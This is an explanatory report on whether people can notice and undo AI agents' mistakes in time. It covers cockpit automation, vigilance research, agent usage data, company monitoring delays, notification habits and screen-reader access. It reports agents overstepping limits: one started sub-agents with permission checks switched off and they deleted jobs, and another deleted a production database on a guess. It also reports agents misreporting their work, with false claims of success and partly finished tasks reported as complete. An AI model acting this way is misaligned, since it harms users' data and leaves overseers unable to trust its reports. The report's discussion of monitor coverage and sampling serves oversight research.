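Indonesia's investigators found that the crew of that second flight, Lion Air 610, countered MCAS more than 20 times. A test that measured only the time to the first response might have counted the flight as a success. The captain was treating the symptom, so each of his corrections lasted only until MCAS started again. The procedure applied to a stabilizer that moved continuously, but this one kept stopping. Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed him the controls. The first officer's corrections were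 too brief to offset MCAS, and the plane dived into the sea.

Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add the symptoms of this fault to their flight manuals and to direct pilots to the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew therefore had information the Lion Air crews had lacked. The first officer called for the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, and using them stopped MCAS.

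But stopping MCAS did not undo its effects. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units on the trim scale, compared with 4.6 before the fault, and was still pushing the nose down. The engines had remained at take-off power, and at the resulting speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that the crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The FAA had mentioned in a note in its order that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before they flipped the switches. Once the motor was disconnected, the crew could no longer use this easier way of restoring the stabilizer. Flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor after about two and a half minutes. They made two brief corrections, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed within about half a minute.

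Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed that it played a central part, but argued that the final report gave too little attention to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at high power. These views can both be right, since a slower plane would have given the crew more time and a trim wheel they could turn by hand, but a safety case has little margin if it depends on a startled crew managing the throttle perfectly during a false stall warning.

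### What regulators changed

In September 2019 the NTSB published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, with seven recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing consider every alert that could accompany a fault in its 737 MAX assessments, and to have other airliners reviewed similarly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and standards for tools that help a crew see which failure to deal with first.

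Faster reactions from the pilots would have helped on the 737 MAX accident flights. The FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after changes that made the pilots' task easier and mostly removed the need to react faster. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. They must also practise the relevant failures in a simulator.

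A US law of December 2020 required that, after two years, new airliners be certified only if their alerting systems distinguish warnings from less urgent messages. Congress later exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX from the deadline, provided Boeing made other safety improvements. In August 2024 the FAA tightened its general rules on safety assessments, partly to limit the danger from faults that stay hidden until a second failure occurs.

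### Watching for rare signals

The crews of the 737 MAX could hardly miss that something was wrong, but someone supervising automation that usually works may miss a failure because there is little to see for long periods. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, describe people as "notoriously inefficient" at prolonged monitoring. Attention to rare signals tends to fall the longer a person watches, which psychologists call the **vigilance decrement**.

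Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals soon start to miss more of them, after Britain's Royal Air Force asked why radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial. Twelve times every half hour, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

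People may miss more signals as a task goes on because they see less well or because they become more reluctant to report what they see. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the beginning and end of a visual task in 99 young adults. They found evidence of both, along with more frequent lapses in which people seemed not to be paying attention at all. Larger or clearer signals on an overseer's display should help with the first problem but not with these lapses.

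When the signs of a mistake disappear for good, the vigilance decrement lowers *q*, the probability of ever noticing the mistake and therefore the upper limit on recoverability. Mackworth's double jumps left no trace, but an agent's mistake may remain in a log or in the damaged file, so an overseer who misses it at first may still find it later.

### From the cockpit to the software agent

A few seconds would be a very optimistic estimate of the reaction time of an agent's overseer. A takeover time usually starts with an alarm designed for one purpose, in a car that has checked that the driver is in the seat. Pilots have a second trained person beside them and practise failures in simulators. An agent's user may be in a meeting when the notification arrives, it may look like 20 others, and the user may never have restored a backup. In the example of the misdirected email, six minutes passed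 before the person looked at their phone.

In other ways, drivers and pilots have a harder task. They have to take over a moving vehicle that they can't simply pause. Many software agents can wait for an answer without causing harm, a deleted file may be recoverable for 30 days, and the overseer usually doesn't need to regain physical control. When a mistake is visible, reversible and not urgent, an untrained person may have more time to spare than an airline pilot.

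Designers of agents can learn more from how these fields measure time than from the times themselves. A test of whether people can undo an agent's mistake should count people who never respond, and should report slow responses as well as the average. Analysts of nuclear power plants also compare the time operators need with the time they have. The test should measure the time until the earlier state is restored, and should show people every other alert that the real failure would produce. If an agent has overwritten a customer database, for example, the test should simulate the failed logins and customer complaints as well as the overwritten records, and should stop timing when the correct records are back, even if the overseer halted the agent much earlier.

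## Usage data and interviews: when overseers are present

Published usage data show how often people interrupt agents, how long agents wait for an answer, and how quickly AI companies review suspicious activity, but they do not directly show how often anyone is watching when an agent acts. Together, the data and interviews suggest that most people watch an agent part of the time and do something else the rest of the time.

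### Interruptions and automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with its models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, compared with a threshold of less than 25 minutes three months earlier. At the January rate, someone who starts 50 turns a day would have one that long about every 20 days, while a company whose staff start 10,000 a day would have about ten a day.

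Most people can sit through a 45-second turn, but its length doesn't show whether they did. Interruptions are better evidence, because only someone who is present can interrupt. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving its actions. People who had completed 750 sessions did this in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50.

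Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that conclusion, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. People supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In others, people already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they add context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The number of turns that contained a mistake is unknown, so these interventions may have addressed most mistakes or very few.

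Automatic approval also lets an action take effect, and its undo window start, while the user is away. Under Claude Code's default settings, the action waits for approval, so a user who goes to lunch delays the work but doesn't lose any files.

The agent sometimes stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such questions protect an absent overseer only when the agent recognises that it is unsure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed, without asking, that the deletion would affect only a test environment.

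Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

### What the figure of 0.8% leaves out

Anthropic also examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

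A Claude model made these judgements. It could consider the conversation leading up to a call, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into a session. The model might therefore judge that deleting a file is reversible because a backup exists, even if the agent deletes the backup two steps later.

Agents make many calls, so even a 0.8% rate of irreversible actions adds up. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action in 100 calls. In the registry by Waghmare and Sufi, 115 of 536 tools, or 21%, were classed as irreversible. The 0.8% and 21% figures can both be right, since agents read and edit files much more often than they send money. The sample behind the 0.8% figure also gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

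More importantly for recoverability, the figure doesn't account for whether anyone would notice a mistake. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, distributed across actions in the same proportions as Anthropic's sample. Eight of them are irreversible. If the overseer misses the undo window for one in ten of the other 992, about 99 more become permanent. More than 90% of the permanent mistakes would then come from actions that the model labelled reversible.

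Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement, including the 73% figure, as upper bounds. When it checked the model's judgements, it found that the model was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved in a call, but sometimes counted people who weren't involved. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message because the agent is moderating it. Even a person correctly counted as involved may only have written the request. The estimates could also miss some involvement, because a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The estimated share of calls with human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

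### Newer figures from inside AI companies

Use of these agents has grown since then. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. For many of those hours, the agent may have been working while its user was in a meeting.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, includes two more recent figures that come closer to showing how much attention people can give. It quotes an October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, or about four minutes for every minute of work. People spend some of that time reading the agent's output and deciding what to ask next, and they may have forgotten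 some sessions. A waiting agent does no further damage, but if it made a mistake before it stopped, the undo window is already running.

OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. If each researcher spent all day watching one agent at a time, together they would see at most 18% of the agents' work (1 ÷ 5.7). People can no longer watch most of the agents' actions as they happen, although they can inspect several agents' results faster than the agents produce them.

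### What people do while an agent works

Interviews help explain why people are absent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | When it happens | Does the overseer have to be present when the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Before the request | No |
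| Planning together with the agent | Before the work begins | No |
| Monitoring | During the work | Yes |
| Reviewing | After the work | No |

Limits and plans can prevent mistakes but don't help anyone notice the ones that still occur. A review can reveal those mistakes, but it may come too late for the overseer to undo them.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, such tests missed every silent defect.

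Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study deliberately chose heavy users. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

How closely people watch also depends on the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Practitioners adjusted their scrutiny based on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences of the action. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention if people can tell beforehand which tasks are dangerous, but the PocketOS deletion began with routine work.

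The practitioners mostly understood an agent through what they could see, such as its outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure what else it was doing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests for permission make it clearer whether an action can be undone. PocketOS could have learned from such a request that the deletion would take effect immediately. The researchers also warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be tired of being asked, so software shouldn't treat those approvals as a sign that the person wants it approved every time.

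Shorter waits cause a different problem, because people can't tell how long they will last. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users, one of whom said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and one had stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But seven sometimes turned to their phones or social media, and one admitted that after opening Twitter they tended to stay longer than they meant to. The same person can therefore notice one mistake in five seconds and take twenty minutes to notice the next.

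Watching didn't always help, either. Participants mostly found the agents' running commentary hard to follow. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate it at all and said, "I basically trust it."

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar habits when they surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and observed three experts using agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. Twelve participants moved to other tasks during long or complex jobs. Some checked back occasionally, while others kept the agent visible on a second monitor or a split screen. Because the agents gave no clear signal of progress or completion, people often checked them long after the agents had finished or become stuck. They then had to work out what had happened from long text logs, which adds to the time needed to understand a mistake.

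Chang and colleagues then built a small window that stays visible while the user works on something else and changes colour as the agent's errors accumulate. In an experiment, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. When they had this display, and a spoken and visual summary on returning to the agent, they performed better overall than with text updates and could step in when the agent went wrong without doing worse at the arithmetic. A display like this can help only while the user is still at the computer.

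### How quickly AI companies review their own agents

AI companies employ people to investigate agents' misbehaviour and use other AI models as monitors to alert them to it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in responding into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy.

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Almost 90% of the total delay of about 2 hours 48 minutes came after the review began. A faster alarm would have helped the person who sent the misdirected email far more than it would have helped OpenAI, because nearly all of the delay in that example came before anyone started looking.

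Other reviews begin much later. According to OpenAI, its monitors examine a conversation within 30 minutes of its end, and staff are then expected to dismiss a flag or pause the agent within another 30 minutes. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, or within a few days when it has just started using a new model. A review after a week may be soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but it is too late to reverse an action that can only be undone within 48 hours.

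The number of flags makes it hard to speed up review. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI models filter and summarise the flags before people see them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, also gives the number reviewed as about 50.

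Pistillo and colleagues also estimate the share of all agent activity that people review. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week correspond to 50 to 100 million transcripts. Fifty reviews would be 0.00005% to 0.0001% of that total. The estimate is rough because the flags and the reviews come from two different Anthropic publications, and the flag rate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Their range for OpenAI, 0.001% to 0.01%, is also inferred from the company's reports and covers only coding agents.

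These percentages could be this small even if the companies miss few problems, because most agent activity is harmless and a good filter would discard most false alarms. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how many genuine problems get past both the filter and the reviewers. The researchers suggest planting mistakes and counting how many go undetected, much as US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

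A sudden increase in flags would also lengthen the delay. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but it isn't clear that they could work fast enough.

### Activity that nobody reviews

Some activity never reaches the monitors. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal traffic examines 25% of the more consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other traffic involving tools. If an incident consists of 100 calls from the second group and the monitor samples each one separately, it has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling at that rate can be used to estimate how often something goes wrong across millions of calls, but it will usually miss a particular mistake.

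In one case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Automatic monitoring covered none of this, so the company found out only when someone noticed the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

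Other actions can go unnoticed because nothing goes missing. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic about incidents in which its models had acted on real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company had the evidence all along but no particular reason to search for it. It began looking through its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

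### Notifications, nights and weekends

Ordinary users have no monitoring team, so once they leave the screen they depend on notifications. *Didn't You See My Message?*, a 2014 field study by Martin Pielot and colleagues, found that phone users took a median of about six minutes to attend to an incoming message. A 30-second hold would end before most of them looked. These messages came from other people, and may well be more interesting than an update from an agent. In another study that year, Pielot's team found that participants received an average of 63.5 notifications a day, so an agent's warning would be one of many.

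A median also gives little information about the slowest responses, many of which are due to sleep. Suppose a person takes six minutes to respond to each alert while awake, sleeps eight hours a night with the phone silenced, and receives alerts at random times. One alert in three arrives during the night and waits four hours on average. The median response time is six minutes, but the mean is about 84 minutes and the longest is eight hours. A ten-minute undo window would be long enough for two thirds of the alerts, and extending it to an hour would add only the few that arrive just before the person wakes up.

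Agents can also work when nobody is on duty. A week has 168 hours, so an agent that runs continuously does about 76% of its work outside its overseer's 40-hour working week.

The table compares several products' undo windows with four ordinary absences. The weekend lasts from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, or 63 hours, and the holiday is two weeks longer. Gmail's Undo Send is technically a hold, since it delays sending the message. Some of the other undo windows depend on the customer's plan or settings.

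| What the user wants back | Time available | One-hour meeting | Eight-hour night | Weekend | Two-week holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email just sent from Gmail | Up to 30 seconds | No | No | No | No |
| Deleted storage volume on Railway | 48 hours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deleted object in Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleted email in Gmail's trash | 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
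| Deleted file on Dropbox | At least 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier version of files edited by Claude Code | 30 days by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the undo window is still open when the person returns, provided the agent has not removed the way to undo the mistake. The person must still notice the mistake and finish undoing it before the window closes.

Every window in this table except the one for sent email lasts through the night, so an overseer who checks the agent's work each morning has little need to react within minutes to deleted files or data. People are most likely to miss the 48-hour window, because it seems long but is shorter than a weekend. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so if Crane had not looked until Monday morning, even the 48 hours that Railway now allows would have passed.

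Coding agents' checkpoints, which save earlier versions of files so that users can restore them, can also miss some changes. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in Claude Code in 2025, they covered changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not those made by commands it ran in a terminal. A user who sees that checkpoints are available could easily assume that they can restore files deleted by such a command.

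The 30-day windows are longer than every absence in the table, but some mistakes stay hidden long after the overseer returns. The April incident at Anthropic went undetected for about three times as long as those windows. A regular list of deletions would solve much of this problem for deleted items. An overseer who reads a complete list every two weeks will learn of each deletion with at least 16 of the 30 days left.

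## Screen readers and other channels through which people perceive an agent's actions

An overseer can be at the computer when an agent makes a mistake and still get no usable sign of it. Most agents display their work visually, and a typical Undo button suits someone who can see and click it. Blind people generally use a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, and a message can disappear before it has been read in full.

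### One item at a time

A sighted person sees a whole page at once and may notice something change in the corner. A screen reader speaks one item at a time, such as a heading, a link or a line of text, and the user moves between items with the keyboard. Pressing Tab moves the keyboard focus, which marks the control that will respond to the next key. Many screen readers also have a virtual cursor for reading, which can move through the page without moving the keyboard focus.

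*From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how screen reader users may have to listen to a long stream of speech to find one element, can miss changes elsewhere on the page, and can be left unsure how to get back after an accidental shift of focus. An agent working in the same window could easily cause the last two problems, because it changes things the user isn't reading and may move the focus as it clicks and types.

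### Live regions

Screen readers normally speak the item the user moves to. Soueidan explains in *Accessible notifications with ARIA Live Regions (Part 1)* that users need another way to learn about changes elsewhere on the page. Developers can mark part of a page as a **live region** to have the screen reader announce changes there.

A live region has one of three settings. With "off", the default, the screen reader doesn't announce a change unless the user's focus is in that region. With "polite", it waits for what MDN's *ARIA*, a reference page for web developers, calls "the next graceful opportunity", such as the end of the current sentence or a pause in typing. With "assertive", the announcement takes priority over polite ones and usually interrupts the current speech.

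A polite announcement waits for the screen reader to finish its current sentence, so it comes late if that sentence is long, and it may not come at all. According to the developer guide *Live Regions*, screen readers keep announcements in a queue, and some empty the queue after an assertive one. If an agent deletes a folder and then loses its internet connection, the user might hear "connection lost" but never "folder deleted". Many screen readers also stop speaking when the user presses a key, so typing can cut off an announcement by accident.

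How developers build the page also matters. The software has to register a new live region before any text appears in it, or the screen reader may miss the text. BATI-ITAO's *ARIA live regions*, a Canadian government course, recommends waiting at least two seconds, while sample code from Vispero, the maker of the screen reader JAWS, waits a quarter of a second. Screen readers also differ, and mgifford's *ARIA Live Regions Best Practices* warns that assertive announcements may not interrupt reliably in every version of the iPhone's screen reader. The accessibility specialist Scott O'Hara adds that while a dialog box has taken over a page, a pop-up outside it may not reach the screen reader.

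Someone who misses a spoken announcement may never learn what the agent did unless there is another record of it. A sighted person who misses a word of an on-screen message can reread it while it is visible.

### An Undo button that lasts five seconds

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in a web application. A pop-up, which web developers call a toast, reads "Folder deleted" and offers an Undo button. It disappears after five seconds, the duration used in Vispero's sample code. Two overseers are at their computers with the application open. One is sighted and uses a mouse, and the other uses a screen reader.

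Developers usually insert such messages at the very end of a page, and in an example from Vispero, the user has to press Tab 29 times to reach the message. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded blind and low-vision people doing everyday computer tasks. The participants averaged 0.85 actions per second. At that pace, the second person would take about 34 seconds to press Tab 29 times.

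| Step completed | Sighted mouse user | Screen-reader user | Basis for the screen-reader time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message appears | 0 s | 0 s | Start of the clock |
| Sees the message, or current speech ends | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | Illustrative |
| Has read or heard "Folder deleted. Undo" | 1.5 s | 4.0 s | Illustrative |
| Decides to restore the folder | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | Illustrative |
| Reaches the Undo button | 3.5 s | 39.1 s | 29 presses at the measured pace |
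| Presses it | 4.0 s | 40.3 s | One more action at that pace |
| Time margin | +1.0 s | −35.3 s | Five seconds minus the total |

All the times for the sighted user are illustrative. The message disappears just as the screen-reader user decides to act.

The 34-second estimate may be too high for some people, because the measured pace includes pauses to listen and varies with the task. Someone who knows that such messages are at the end of the page could jump there and step back to the button. If this took three actions, they would press Undo after about 8.5 seconds. They would still miss the five-second window but be well within the 30 seconds that Gmail allows, whereas the person who pressed Tab 29 times would miss both.

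O'Hara describes further obstacles. A live region conveys a message's words but not its element types, so a user who hears "Undo" has to guess whether to search for a button or a link. Some pages keep a message open while the mouse or keyboard focus is on it, but with certain screen readers the virtual cursor counts as neither, and the message can vanish just after the user finds it. If they press Undo in time, the page has to put the focus somewhere sensible, or they may have to start again from the top. They might then want to check that the folder is back.

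A longer display time would help, but designers can also spare users from searching for the undo button. O'Hara recommends putting a second undo button in the page itself, for example where the deleted item was, or keeping the message in a notification history. Vispero treats any message that contains a button as a dialog box and moves the focus to it, and the message stays until the user closes it. This works well for a single deletion, but an agent that makes 40 changes would interrupt its overseer 40 times, and the overseer would probably learn to close the dialogs without listening.

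### What the accessibility rules require

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). They consist of numbered criteria at three levels, from A, the most basic, to AAA. Three of the criteria apply directly to the pop-up.

Criterion 2.2.1, Timing Adjustable, is at Level A. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* states that for each time limit set by the content, at least one of the following must be true:

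| Option | Condition |
|---|---|
| Turn off | The user can turn off the limit before encountering it |
| Adjust | The user can change the limit in advance, choosing from a wide range that extends to at least ten times the default |
| Extend | The user receives a warning before time expires, has at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar, and can extend it at least ten times |
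| Real-time exception | The limit is a required part of a real-time event, such as an auction, and no alternative is possible |
| Essential exception | The limit is essential, and extending it would invalidate the activity |
| 20-hour exception | The limit is longer than 20 hours |

The number ten means different things in the second and third options. MacDonald (2020) explained on a W3C mailing list that the second requires a single adjustment to ten times the default, while the third requires ten separate extensions. A five-second message that users can adjust to 50 seconds would satisfy the second option and leave the screen-reader user in the example almost ten seconds to spare. To satisfy the third option, the message would have to stay on screen longer, because five seconds is too short for a 20-second warning.

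W3C based both the tenfold extension and the 20-second response time on "clinical experience and other guidelines". If a page allows 15 seconds to press a switch, W3C expects 150 seconds to be enough for almost everyone who has trouble doing so. It considers 20 seconds enough for almost anyone to press any switch when asked whether they need more time, though it acknowledges that some people would fail at any length. A much longer wait creates a security risk, since people often walk away from payment terminals without signing off and a stranger could take over. W3C chose 20 hours because it is longer than a full waking day.

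These reasons concern people who are present but need more time. The 20-hour exception covers Railway's 48-hour window, so a designer can satisfy the criterion and still leave an overseer who is away for a weekend with no chance to undo a mistake.

Criterion 3.3.4, at Level AA, applies to web pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions for the user, modify or delete data the user controls in a storage system, or submit the user's test answers. According to W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008), at least one of three conditions must hold:

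- Reversible: the user can reverse the submission.
- Checked: the page checks the user's data for input errors and gives the user an opportunity to correct them.
- Confirmed: the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising the submission.

The criterion is meant to protect people with disabilities from serious consequences of a mistake. Guidance from the City of Calgary gives buying non-refundable airline tickets and ordering shares as examples. The criterion sets no minimum time for reversing a submission, so a short undo window could satisfy the first condition, subject to the separate rule on time limits. An agent also weakens the other two conditions. If it fills in the form, reads the summary and clicks "Confirm", the overseer sees none of the required checks, even though the page offered them all.

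Criterion 4.1.3, also at Level AA, covers status messages. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* defines these as changes in content that inform the user about the result of an action, a waiting state, the progress of a process or the existence of errors, without a change of context such as a new window or a shift of focus. Web pages and other content written in markup languages must let software identify these messages "through role or properties", as a properly coded live region does, so that assistive technology can present them without moving the focus.

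W3C explains that the criterion doesn't require new status messages, so a page that displays nothing when an agent deletes a folder doesn't violate it. Assistive technology may also delay or suppress a message according to the user's preferences, so the user may not hear it before the undo window closes.

### The dispute over disappearing messages

Accessibility specialists disagree about whether a message that disappears by itself breaks criterion 2.2.1. In a June 2025 discussion on a W3C mailing list, Michael Livesey argued that it doesn't if the message requires no action, because the criterion exists to give people time to act. McShane Alexandria (2025) replied that such messages almost always break the rule, because they often contain what people need to understand what has just happened, and many people can't read or hear them in time. Adam Cooper doubted that they necessarily break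 it, and pointed out that designers are unlikely to give them up. Green (2025) took the strictest view, that a page may remove a status message automatically only after 20 hours.

Green's statement is too strong as a general rule, since the criterion also permits limits that users can turn off, adjust or extend. W3C's own explanation falls between the two sides. In its example, an email program shows a notice of new mail for five seconds. W3C says this sets no time limit because users can find the mail in their inbox. If they had no other way to get the information or perform the same function, each notice would have to meet the criterion.

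The dispute matters less when a pop-up contains the only Undo button. Livesey's argument doesn't justify letting that pop-up disappear, because the user has to act, and neither does the inbox example, because the user has no other way to restore the folder. If the application also keeps deleted folders in a recycle bin, W3C's reasoning suggests that the pop-up can disappear. But the user still needs to know that the folder is in the bin, and someone who never heard the announcement has no reason to look there, especially if an agent deleted the folder.

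### How blind and sighted people use computers

In the A11y-CUA study, eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people each attempted the same 60 computer tasks, such as renaming files and editing documents. They did the work themselves, so the study shows how long people take to do such tasks, not how long they take to notice an agent's error.

| Average | Blind and low-vision participants | Sighted participants |
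|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 211 s | 92 s |
| Keyboard and mouse actions per task | 179 | 73 |
| Actions per second | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Success rate | About 85% | 99% |

The two groups performed actions at nearly the same pace, but blind and low-vision participants needed more than twice as many. About 72% of their key presses were Tab or arrow keys used to move around. Tasks that usually involved several applications took them 297 seconds on average, compared with 143 for sighted participants, partly because they often lost their place when switching applications. An overseer who leaves a document to check on an agent may lose their place in the same way.

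Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also observed a habit they call "verify-before-commit". Blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish, then often repeated an action to confirm that it had worked. This slowed them down but prevented some mistakes. Repeating an undo command could be risky, since the second press may also reverse an earlier change.

Participants varied widely around the averages. One formatted a Word document in 79 seconds with 39 actions, while another took 245 seconds and used 448 actions. Some may be faster on their own computers, since the participants worked on the researchers' laptops, mostly through remote access, and two tried personal shortcuts that did not work there.

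The researchers then gave the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from 2025. In one recurring failure, it completed every step except the last, such as pressing Save or Apply. Blind participants listened for confirmations such as "Saved" to make sure a task was finished. If an agent never presses Save, the overseer has to notice that the confirmation is missing.

### Errors that sounded like successes

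Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent to use for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks. The researchers checked the results against the requests and the recorded screens:

| Result of a task reported as complete | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 189 |
| The agent clearly made an error in carrying out the task | 113 |
| The request left out details, so fields stayed empty or kept their default values, or a criterion stayed unclear | 107 |
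| Several options fitted the request, and the agent picked one | 75 |

By this count, 61% of the reports of success were wrong. The standard is strict, because someone who asks for the cheapest sparkling water may be happy to get any of three equally cheap flavours. Even if every case in the last row counted as correct, 45% of the reports would be wrong.

The researchers later interviewed the participants about a few of their tasks. In 95% of the ambiguous cases, participants had never realised there were several valid options. The percentage comes from very few cases, but it suggests that *q*, the probability of ever noticing, can be close to zero for this kind of error. A longer undo window would not help these users unless something later revealed the choice, such as the wrong flavour arriving.

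Participants also completed tasks about five times faster with the agent, taking 42 seconds per task compared with 217 using a screen reader alone. But someone who moves through a list of products with a screen reader hears the alternatives along the way. With the agent, participants heard only the result, so they lost their best opportunity to notice a questionable choice.

More audio feedback does not necessarily solve this problem. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week diary study in which eight blind people used an agent on their own computers. The software gave audio feedback after each action and when the agent considered the task complete. Participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. GPT-5 completed 661 (52.5%), partly completed 431 and failed at 166. When the researchers repeated the commands with four other models, success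 rates ranged from 37.9% to 48.5%. Newer models probably fail less often, but their remaining errors may be just as hard to detect by ear.

In the partly completed tasks, GPT-5 finished an average of 68% of the necessary steps, which can make the result sound right. When asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. A user who hears that the action succeeded would have to go back and check the text's size to discover the mistake. In another case, an agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. The user can't easily disprove such a report, because they would first have to find the menu containing the option.

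Annotators judged these outcomes from recorded actions and screenshots, so the success rates don't measure how many errors the participants noticed or how quickly. The rates also exclude tasks that people chose not to delegate. Some participants avoided using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, where a missed error could be especially harmful. Participants wanted the agent to check with them before actions that are hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

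### Pausing at choices

Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when a request leaves a choice open. At each step, it generates questions about possible ambiguities and tries to answer them. If it finds a real choice and has enough information to describe the options, it stops and presents them in a form that works with a screen reader. It also plays a different sound when it clicks, types, needs an answer or finishes an action.

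The first test of Morae's pauses used 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. Morae succeeded at 65.6% of those, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator agent. On the other tasks, it did worse than Operator (44.8% compared with 55.5%), partly because it sometimes paused unnecessarily. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about 30% of the necessary ones. An overseer who gets used to Morae asking about choices might therefore wrongly assume that when it doesn't ask, there is nothing to choose.

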